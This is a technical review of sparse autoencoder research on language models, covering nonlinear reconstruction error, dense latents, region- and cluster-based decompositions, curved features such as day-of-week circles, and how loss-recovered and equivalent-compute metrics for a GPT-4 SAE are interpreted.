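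Zaher and colleagues argue that the constant comes partly from curvature. If activations lie near a curved surface with $d$ dimensions, the flat region spanned by a sparse combination of latents can match the surface's slope at a point but not all of its bending. Matching both can take up to $d + d(d+1)/2$ directions, or 135 when $d = 15$. They estimate $d$ at about 15 to 26 in the six layers, so 50 active latents are too few. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and dimension also had higher constants.

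In real models, curvature and dimension rise and fall together, so the group also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. At the largest dictionary size, on surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in error and dimension alone explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

This makes curvature a plausible cause of large errors in dictionaries of realistic size, but it does not show that the error is permanent, as Shi and colleagues also note for curved features. An SAE could give every small patch of the surface its own latent, as happened in some of the simulations by Michaud and colleagues, and adding latents would then keep reducing the error. If the SAE reconstructs each point from its nearest latent alone, the squared error falls roughly as $W^{-2/d}$. With ten times as many latents,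 the error falls by 26% for a surface with 15 dimensions and by 16% for one with 26. The curve without a constant falls by 18%, so such slow progress would be hard to distinguish from a true limit.

The SAEs' training schedule is another reason to doubt the exact value. The published Gemma SAEs with up to 16,384 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,768 to 524,288 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. Under a rule from Gao and colleagues, the number of tokens needed grows as $W^{0.65}$, where $W$ is the number of latents. If 4 billion tokens were enough for 16,384 latents, 524,288 latents would need about 38 billion and a million would need about 60 billion, almost four times what was used. Undertrained large SAEs have more error than fully trained ones would, which flattens the curve and probably makes the fitted constant too high.

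### Does the nonlinear error differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether the nonlinear error differs from the linear error in content or only in how easily a regression predicts it.

The first test repeats the prediction of squared length on each part separately. Across 329 SAEs, a linear regression predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error much less well than that of the linear error. By the same reasoning as in the two-feature example, this suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. But the comparison was uneven from the start, because the linear error is by definition a linear function of the activation, while the nonlinear error is what remains after a regression has removed everything it can predict.

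For the second test, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,384 latents. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict when the latents fire. It did about five percentage points better on the latents from the linear error.

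Both differences are small for parts that supposedly differ in kind. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, compared with 46% for the other part, so much of that error has structure. But the latents this SAE found need not be new features. If the original SAE regularly reconstructs a known feature at the wrong strength, a second SAE can learn that mistake and produce a latent with a sensible label.

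In the third test, Engels and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the model's lost prediction accuracy this restored. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have done slightly better. The nonlinear error therefore contains something the later layers use, or at least something whose absence disrupts them.

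These tests moderately support the claim that the two parts differ in their mix of contents, but only weakly support the stronger claim that the nonlinear error is not made of features.

### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

An SAE's encoder chooses the active latents in a single step, which *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes as trading precision for speed. The result can be poor when latents overlap. Suppose two latents have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the activation equals the second direction exactly. A simple encoder that projects the activation onto each direction gives the first latent a strength of 0.8 and the second a strength of 1. If both stay active, the reconstruction is $(1.6, 0.6)$ instead of $(0.8, 0.6)$. A trained encoder can use thresholds to avoid many such mistakes, but not all. The loss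 of accuracy relative to the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that it disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and well enough trained.

Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which repeatedly picks the latent that best matches the remaining error, then adjusts the strengths of all the latents chosen so far. It stops when it has used as many latents as the original encoder did. In the example, it would pick the second latent and have no error left.

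For the layer 20 SAEs, pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The nonlinear error therefore probably doesn't come mainly from the encoder's choice of latents, although pursuit can only use directions the SAE has already learned.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds a similar procedure, matching pursuit, into the SAE itself. Each step removes all the remaining error along the chosen direction, so the error keeps falling with more steps. If the dictionary's directions span the whole activation space, the error approaches zero, but by then the code may no longer be sparse. The error that researchers call dark matter therefore depends on how many latents they allow.

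In their second attempt, Engels and colleagues predicted the error at layer 20 separately from SAE reconstructions of each of the three components that add up to the activation there (the previous layer's activation and the outputs of the attention module and the MLP). Each reconstruction predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. So the SAEs for the earlier components retain some information that the layer-20 SAE loses, which could help researchers who trace how information moves through the model.

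The layer-20 reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, partly because that error is defined as $x - \hat{x} - M^*x$, which includes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

### How missing features can look nonlinear

The argument against missing features depends on a linear map being able to find them, which superposition can prevent. Suppose one feature pushes an activation up along a single dimension, another pushes it down equally often and equally hard, and the two almost never occur together. If an SAE has learned only the first, its error consists entirely of the second, which is an ordinary sparse feature. But a linear map from the activation can predict only half of that error's variance, and the other half counts as nonlinear error, because a linear function cannot be zero for all positive values and nonzero for negative ones.

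This effect can be much larger in a space with many dimensions. Suppose that independent features point evenly in all directions and that the missing ones account for a share $q$ of the variance. The best linear prediction of the error is then simply $qx$. It explains a share $q$ of the error and leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} = q(1-q).$$

If the missing features account for 20% of the variance, a linear map predicts only 20% of the error, and the remaining 80% looks nonlinear even though it consists entirely of missing features.

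An experiment by Engels and colleagues shows this pattern. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and imitated a smaller dictionary by leaving some features out. They added no noise, so missing features were the only source of error. The reconstruction and the linear prediction together explained least when an intermediate number of features was missing, although they should have explained everything. The results formed a parabola, as does the formula $q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = \tfrac12$.

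Engels and colleagues think their method failed because random directions imitate real activations poorly. When they built activations from the latents of a real SAE instead, the method worked. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of the error introduced by the SAE had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise they added to the reconstruction. But that test used only features an SAE had already found, at most about 16,000 of them. The model may have far more, and SAEs may miss those that are harder to separate from the others.

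The formula cannot fully explain the reconstruction error in Gemma. At 16,384 latents, it predicts that a linear map would explain 31% of the error, but Engels and colleagues found that it explained about half. The formula also predicts that the nonlinear error would fall from 0.21 to 0.17 by a million latents, but they found that it stayed roughly constant. The missing features therefore don't overlap evenly with everything else, though a more moderate overlap could still put some of them in the nonlinear error.

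O'Neill and colleagues provide evidence that some of the linear error consists of missing features. Both the size of the error and the error vector were less predictable for their medical SAEs than for general SAEs. We would expect this if training on medical text had supplied some of the missing features, though the uniform exam questions may again explain part of the difference.

### Inaccurate directions, dense components and interactions

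A dictionary can also contain a latent for the right feature whose direction is slightly wrong. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.9, even the best strength leaves $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of that feature's variance in the error. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found this problem in artificial data with known features and traced most of the error to wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a slower iterative method helped only modestly, and correcting the lengths of the learned directions had no effect. This is consistent with pursuit failing to reduce the nonlinear error in Gemma. But this kind of error grows in proportion to the feature's strength, so a linear map can predict it wherever it can recover the feature, and some of it probably belongs to the lasting linear error instead.

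Even in an optimal dictionary, a latent's direction can be distorted when concepts form a hierarchy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses the example of a labrador feature that can be active only when a dog feature is. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent includes part of the labrador direction. Suppose a fifth of dogs are labradors, the labrador feature has strength 1, and the dog latent always fires equally strongly. The best dog latent then includes 0.2 of the labrador direction. This leaves an error in that direction of 0.8 for labradors and −0.2 for all other dogs, so the lack of a labrador latent causes errors even on tokens where the labrador feature is inactive.

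The same study gives a rare example of reconstruction errors whose contents can be identified. It took SAEs trained on general web text and tested them on program code. The clearest signs of missing structure came from latents that responded to white space in the code. On the web text, the same latents had represented formatting or individual bytes.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows in theory how features can shrink or vanish when they are not sparse enough for the encoder to separate. An autoencoder can therefore miss even a common feature because of the other features active alongside it.

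Dense components may also account for some of the error. A component that is always active along a single direction is easy to reconstruct, but it uses up latents that could represent something else. Shi and colleagues report that one SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, although changing the activation along it had no effect on the model after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's behaviour used only two latents for that direction.

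Some of the error in ordinary SAEs may therefore come from forcing a dense component into a sparse dictionary. Delisle and Tan prove that a component along one direction has infinitely many exact reconstructions, including some whose latents barely resemble each other's. One such reconstruction uses two latents that are mostly perpendicular to the component, with perpendicular parts that cancel. If each latent is at 80 degrees to the component, removing one creates a perpendicular error 2.8 times as large as the component. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the right units.

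A dense component that spreads over many dimensions is harder to handle because a few latents cannot capture it. If it occupies directions of its own, a linear map can still predict it, so it would appear as lasting linear error. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel beside the sparse dictionary to absorb these components.

Finally, the model may represent some combinations of features as more than the sum of the individual features. *PolySAE* (2026) allows for this by adding decoder terms that depend on the products of two or three latents' strengths. An ordinary SAE can represent such an interaction only with an extra latent for each combination, and a thousand features form almost half a million pairs. Two independent features that each occur on 1% of tokens occur together on one token in 10,000, so with an ordinary SAE their interaction would look much like a rare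 concept. If products of known latents predicted a substantial part of the nonlinear error on new text, interactions would be a better explanation than missing features.

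## The case that the dense middle is interpretable with other units

Some of what an SAE fails to reconstruct may be active on most text or spread over several dimensions. Supporters of the other-units view try to interpret such components as lines, regions or curves. Their evidence concerns two senses of "middle". Dense latents are in the middle in the sense that they activate often, while methods that divide up the whole cloud of activations examine its crowded part directly.

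### Latents that fire on much of the text

Sun and colleagues worked mainly with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 latents for each layer. Few of these latents are dense, meaning that they fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. The last layer has a little over 100 dense latents, so at least ten of the latents active on an average token are dense.

Dense latents could be a by-product of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set that part of every activation to zero. A new SAE trained on the altered activations learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. They got the same result with 32,768 latents.

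If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they would have reappeared in the remaining directions. They did not, so they must reflect something in the activations. However, the control matches only the number of latents removed, not their variance, and dense latents probably carry more variance than the same number of ordinary ones. A stricter control would remove ordinary directions with equal variance, which would show whether density itself matters.

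Most of the densest latents come in opposed pairs. For latents with encoder directions $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$, Sun and colleagues compute

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

If both cosines are −0.97, the score is 0.94. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but none were found. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern also appears in GPT-2 and in SAEs with a different design.

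Pairs make sense because a latent's strength cannot be negative, so a signal that takes both signs, such as "early or late in the sentence", needs one latent for each sign. If one fires on 45% of tokens and its opposite on 40%, the model uses the line the two latents share on 85% of tokens. The natural unit is then that line, with a signed position on it, and a label for either latent describes only half of it.

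Even the line may be the wrong unit. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same dense subspace but not the same individual latents within it. Infinitely many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and when the model uses both dimensions on nearly every token, sparsity does little to favor one pair over another. A single dense latent may therefore mix two interpretable signals.

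### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents with an automatic test for each kind:

| Kind | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Context | Steering shifts the continuation towards the expected topic in over 75% of the cases where the topic changes | Middle layers |
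| Entropy regulation | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where the model's output step is least sensitive | Last layers |
| Letters | At least 90 of the 100 most affected next tokens start with the same letter | Last layer |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predict firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that component | Various layers |

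Some of these latents have simple explanations. A model always has to track roughly how far it is into a sentence, for instance to predict a full stop. Line breaks that the researchers inserted only for formatting did not affect the paragraph latents, so these latents seem to track real paragraphs. In the last layer, one latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 next tokens it affects most begin with R.

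The entropy latents are harder to interpret from text because the examples where they fire look unrelated, and their directions barely favour any particular token. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Removing one opposed pair of these latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and freezing the step that rescales the activation before the output made this effect considerably smaller. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence. Some other entropy latents had almost no effect, so passing the test for this category does not establish what a latent does.

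The context latents suggest that a unit's meaning can change from one text to another. In one text, an opposed pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from press conferences. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which side's topic the continuation resembled. For the highest-scoring pairs, this judge rated 2–5% of continuations unclear when its examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. These directions may mark which of the current topics is active, much as "the former" and "the latter" do. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could also represent a general property that nobody has managed to describe.

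A latent can also be dense simply because of the mix of text it is measured on. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) measures how unevenly a latent fires across languages and finds that some frequent latents are specific to one language. In the same model, a latent for French would be dense in a collection that is 20% French and rare in an English one.

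Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense latents. That share probably overstates how many are interpretable, because it appears to include latents that match the first principal component, which they describe as generally not immediately interpretable. They suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Many frequent latents resist a label

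Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and asked a language model to explain the latents. At every level of sparsity, the more often a latent fired, the less accurately its explanation predicted its activity.

They also showed how to get rid of most dense latents. The usual sparsity penalty is proportional to $L_0$, the sum of the firing frequencies $f_i$, so it does not distinguish one very frequent latent from many rare ones. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which makes the penalty proportional to

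$$\sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right),$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. Suppose $f_0 = 0.1$. A latent that fires on half of all tokens then costs 3.0, while fifty latents that each fire on 1% cost only 0.55 in total. Under the usual penalty, both cost 0.5.

The new penalty removed nearly all the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Average interpretability, weighted by how often each latent fires, stayed the same or improved. This is compatible with the retraining experiment, which deleted the dense subspace from the activations. Here the subspace was still present, and the SAE presumably rebuilt most of it from less frequent latents. A signal can therefore be dense in the model without needing a dense latent in the dictionary.

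A reader commenting on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that frequent latents may be the axes of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them would raise the interpretability score but move the dictionary further from the model's own features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues are unsure whether their method is an improvement.

The way researchers score explanations may also understate how interpretable dense latents are. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that latents are easiest to interpret at their highest activations. For a latent that fires on a third of all tokens, the strongest few dozen examples are a poor guide to the rest. And if scoring pools examples from many texts, a context latent would appear meaningless even if it has a clear meaning within each text.

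*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) ranked latents by dominance, the average share of a token's total latent activity that a latent supplies. The paper tested more than 600 SAEs. It gave a language model an explanation of a latent and three examples, with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the examples by activation. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the others 64.1%.

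The gap persisted among latents with similar firing frequencies, but it was small and depended on the type of SAE. It was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK, while JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, showed no significant gap. A quarter of a dictionary includes many more latents than just the dense ones, so the result is only weak evidence about the densest. It does suggest that the latents contributing most to a reconstruction are about as readable as the rest.

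Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents are more redundant. In Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activation made "aim" more likely as the next word. The labels describe when each latent fires but not the effect they share, so here too the better unit may be larger than one latent.

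### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe an activation by where it lies in the cloud. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that covers the cloud with overlapping regions. Each region has a centre and a few directions along which its members vary:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centroid of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, $z$ is the activation's position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The method works as follows:

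1. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts a sample of 4 million activations into groups, whose averages become the starting centroids.
2. Each region receives ten local directions, which start at random.
3. Training on 100 million activations adjusts the centroids, directions, noise and region sizes to make the observed activations as probable as possible.
4. For each activation, the model computes the probability that it belongs to each region, $R_k(x) = \pi_k\,p(x \mid k) \big/ \sum_i \pi_i\,p(x \mid i)$, where $\pi_k$ is the region's share of the data.
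5. The reconstruction adds the centroid to the offset along the local directions, weighted by these probabilities if several regions are plausible.

The local directions affect which region an activation joins. Suppose region A is centred at $(0, 0)$ with a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically, and an equally common region B is centred at $(6, 3)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. An activation at $(6, 0)$ has about a 90% probability of belonging to A, because members of A often lie that far out horizontally. K-means would assign it to B, because B's centre is half as far away as A's.

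The method assigns every activation to a region, so it has no equivalent of the rejected seeds in the susceptibility clustering. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions are narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose local directions separate sports leagues from government bodies and historic registers. Others are broad, such as one for genres of fiction. Larger themes cover several neighbouring regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

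To compare readability with SAEs, the group broke 50 activations per method into parts, labelled each part as interpretable or not, and computed the interpretable share of the parts' total length. The average was 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for SAEs. Several differences in the procedure favour regions:

- A centroid is an absolute position, so its length includes whatever all activations have in common. An SAE puts much of that into a constant term, which this score leaves out.
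- The judges accepted an SAE latent if an existing description of it fitted the context. They accepted a local offset if the activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that the farthest members of the region lacked, which is a different standard.
- The score covers only the reconstruction. Ten directions per region may leave much of the activation unexplained, and a high score would not reveal it.

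The causal tests are more informative. One benchmark, RAVEL, asks whether researchers can change a single attribute that the model associates with an entity, such as a city's continent, by replacing part of its activation. A second task does the same for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A learned mask selects which parts of the SAE or region decomposition to replace. The last column shows DAS, a method that learns the relevant subspace from labelled examples:

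| Model and task | SAE | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
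| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

Regions beat SAEs on all eight tasks, but Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to the benchmark's own training data, which probably gave them an advantage over SAEs trained on general text. Principal components scored 74.3% on multiple choice in Llama, which was also better than regions.

In Gemma, using only the centroids left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged but cut the multiple-choice score from about 80% to 39%. Gemma apparently encodes a city's continent in which region the activation lies in, and the position of an answer in variation within a region.

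To test steering, they moved an activation partway towards a centroid and had a language model score the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's description. The median score was about twice that of SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting the model with the concept worked better still, as did a supervised steering method. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

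### Groups that cover every point

A simpler experiment used k-means alone on nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, excluding the first token of each text. It sorted a sample of one million activations into 64 groups, then repeatedly split each group in two until there were 2,048. It then assigned every activation in the full set to the group with the nearest centroid.

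Many of the 64 groups already had an obvious theme, such as adjectives, place names or biomedical terms. The noun group later split into physical nouns and more abstract ones. At the finest level, the word "in" had separate groups for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. Not every split was meaningful. When the verb group divided, for example, "is", "was", "are" and "be" ended up on both sides.

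The coherence test gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, with the relevant token marked in each snippet. One set came from a single group, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 other groups. The model identified the single-group set in about 97% of 500 trials, where guessing would give 50%. When latents from an SAE with 65,536 entries replaced the groups, it succeeded in about 79% of trials.

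This test is rather easy. The judge saw the 20 snippets closest to the group's centroid. With 64 groups, each group had about 161,000 candidates, so these snippets were the most typical 0.01%. Each SAE latent had only about 39 candidates, so its set included many weak examples. Much of the gap between 97% and 79% could come from this difference.

The judge may also have succeeded only by noticing a repeated word. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) collected activations for up to 10,000 nouns in varied contexts. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, an activation's nearest neighbours almost all came from the same noun. In the final layers, the share of same-noun neighbours fell to between 20% and 40% for the most varied samples, still far above chance. If something similar holds at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,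 the snippets nearest to a centroid often contain the same marked word, while the decoys contain 20 different ones. A harder test would take the decoys from neighbouring groups or use the same word in both sets. It could start with the three groups for "in".

The experiment does not show whether central groups are as readable as outlying ones, because it reports no scores by position. The preprocessing also removed distance from the centre by subtracting the average activation and rescaling every vector to length one, so tokens near the average counted as much in the clustering as those far from it. The comparison could still be made by measuring how far each group's members lay from the average before rescaling, and by judging random members as well as typical ones. Shafran and colleagues' labels are also based on typical members, since they come from the most probable members of each region.

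### Circles, curves and a sphere

Regions cut a continuous concept into pieces, but the circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B suggest treating such a concept as a single unit. Engels and colleagues, who studied these circles, call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. On a circle, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates are not independent.

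"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" found circular representations of days, months and years in GPT-2 by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions. For each group, it rebuilt the activations from those latents alone and examined the shape of the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined measure of irreducibility, and the individual latents in them were pieces of a larger unit.

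The researchers then tested whether larger models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did better on months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" also lay closer to Sunday on the circle than "very late on Monday" did.

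This is strong evidence for a unit that no single latent captures, but it has little to do with the crowded middle, because names of days are a small part of ordinary text. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a model that has them can't necessarily calculate with them. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

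*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a better example of a common signal. It studies how a model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the running character count as a position on a curve, and many attention heads each contribute part of the curve. Every token in such text has a count, so the signal is always present. Dictionary features split the curve into many small pieces, which the paper calls "a kind of complexity tax on the interpretation".

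Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for age, temperature, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next changed the model's output smoothly. To find which latents belong together, they look for latents that fire together more or less often than expected, because comparing directions is not enough. For example, if four latents cover a circle at right angles, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0 and opposite ones −1, so a search for similar directions would not group any of them.

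However, averaging can make a curve look cleaner than it is. If tokens for one temperature scatter with a standard deviation of 5, the average of 400 of them has a standard error of only 0.25. The averages could then form a smooth line with steps of 1, even though it would be almost impossible to tell a single token's temperature from its position. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own results on ordered quantities.

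Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested for a curved structure, the sphere of the night sky. They gave seven open models prompts about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, without mentioning coordinates. They then predicted each object's position using a linear map from the top eight principal components to a sphere, fitted to the other objects. The predictions were good in all but one model, with median errors as low as 12–21 degrees, compared with about 90 for random guesses.

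The sphere is prominent only when the prompt concerns positions in the sky. With general prompts about the same objects, it almost vanished from the top components. How prominent a concept is can therefore depend on the collection of text used. It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for, because the coordinates they give when asked directly are much more accurate than those recovered from the sphere.

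It is unclear how much of a model consists of such shapes. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses an autoencoder designed to find curved features, but still concludes that most concepts are linear. Its plots usually show a large cloud near zero with one or a few directions sticking out, which is closer to the edge view. By contrast, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites work in which steering along a curved structure changes a model's choices smoothly, while steering off the structure can destroy the model's fluency.

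### Can any partition be labelled?

The main objection is that people can find a theme in almost any group of texts. For example, someone could sort tokens by whether the previous word has an even number of letters. Both groups would have an exact label, but few people would expect a language model to use the distinction.

Several results suggest that labelling is too easy. Annotators of Shafran and colleagues' regions could answer "no pattern", but they and the language model rarely did. Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen SAEs scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. Zhang and Wang tested several scoring methods on a correct explanation and one that swapped high and medium activations. Their ranking test scored the correct one higher for all 80 artificial features, while methods that only check whether a latent fires did so for at most 22.

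Testing labels on held-out examples rules out those that fit only the examples someone has already seen. The night-sky sphere passes this test, since each object's position comes from a map fitted without that object. Zhang and Wang's ranking test applies the same check to explanations of latents. The explanations score around 60%, where chance is 17%, so they contain real information. But the rule about even numbers of letters would also pass, because it is just as accurate on new text.

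Causal tests rule that out if changing the supposed unit has no effect on the model. They are most convincing when researchers can use the unit to predict many specific outcomes. The circle for days allows this, because each position on it should produce a different answer for each number of days added. Steering towards a centroid is weaker evidence. In the k-means experiment, replacing the last activation of "import java" with the centroid of a group for "org" made the model continue as if the text had said "org". The average of any compact set of "org" activations would probably do the same, wherever the group's boundaries lay.

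To test whether the exact boundaries matter, researchers need to compare the groups with arbitrary ones that are equally compact. They could pick 2,048 activations at random and assign every other activation to the nearest of these. Shuffling the tokens among groups would be too weak a control, because it would also destroy the similarity between neighbours. The k-means experiment uses only an SAE as its baseline, and Shafran and colleagues compare their regions mainly with SAEs and supervised methods. Much of the advantage could therefore come from describing a token by its neighbours, regardless of where the boundaries lie.

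If random centres did equally well, we could no longer claim that the learned groups are the model's own units. The crowded middle would still be interpretable in a weaker sense, because we could learn something about a token from its neighbours even without natural borders between groups.

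## How much of the model's computation current methods miss

We would like to know how much of the model the best units account for, whether those are latents, regions or curves. Published answers range from about 10% to 98%, and both of those figures describe the same SAE. The answers differ because some measure the share of a vector that a dictionary rebuilds, others the share of the model's skill at predicting text, and others the share of the steps that lead to one answer.

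### Loss recovered

The fraction of variance unexplained gives every direction the same importance, whether or not later layers use it. A test closer to the model's function puts the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the activation $x$, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and measures the loss on the next token. Researchers often turn this loss into a percentage by comparing it with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

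$$R = \frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{model}}}.$$

At $R = 1$ the reconstruction does no harm, and at $R = 0$ it is no better than a list of zeros.

OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that it recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that sets the residual stream to zero. They give the figure only for completeness, because they consider this baseline too easy. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the model has computed about the text so far, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss.

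Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary text. Replacing one layer's activations with zeros raises the loss to 12.0, which is slightly worse than guessing at random among 100,000 tokens. Replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction raises it only to 2.18, so the SAE recovers 9.82 of the 10-point increase, or 98.2%. If the baseline were instead a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency, with a loss of 7.0, the same SAE would recover 96.4%.

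### Equivalent training compute

When an SAE's reconstruction replaces a language model's original activations, the model predicts text less accurately. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure this drop by how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures can be correct because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute, so that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%. For the model in the example,

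$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{C_{\mathrm{model}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\mathrm{model}}}{L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{2.0}{2.18}\right)^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

Using an SAE that recovers 98.2% of the loss is therefore equivalent to removing 82% of the training compute. With an exponent of 0.0375, 10% of the compute would remain, as in OpenAI's estimate. These are round numbers for illustration, not GPT-4's actual losses.

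The same increase in loss is also equivalent to losing a larger share of compute in a better model. If the original loss were 3.0 and the SAE again added 0.18, the loss recovered would hardly change, at 98.0%, but the equivalent compute would be 31%. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, SAEs needed more total latents to reach the same reconstruction error on larger models in the GPT-4 family.

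A model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute can still do a great deal, because most of a model's skill comes from the first tenth of its training compute. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE captures only a tenth of what GPT-4 does. The figure can also understate how much information the SAE preserves, because a reconstruction may put the activation somewhere the later layers weren't trained on. This can hurt predictions even if the necessary information is still there.

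In another respect, the figure is generous because it counts every latent as understood. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* reports that many of the GPT-4 latents were hard to understand or fired on text unrelated to their supposed concept. It also reports OpenAI's view that a complete dictionary would need billions or trillions of latents.

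### Replacing every MLP

The GPT-4 experiment changed only one layer. A transcoder allows a more demanding test because it can replace an MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from its input, rather than reconstructing an activation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders and favours transcoders.

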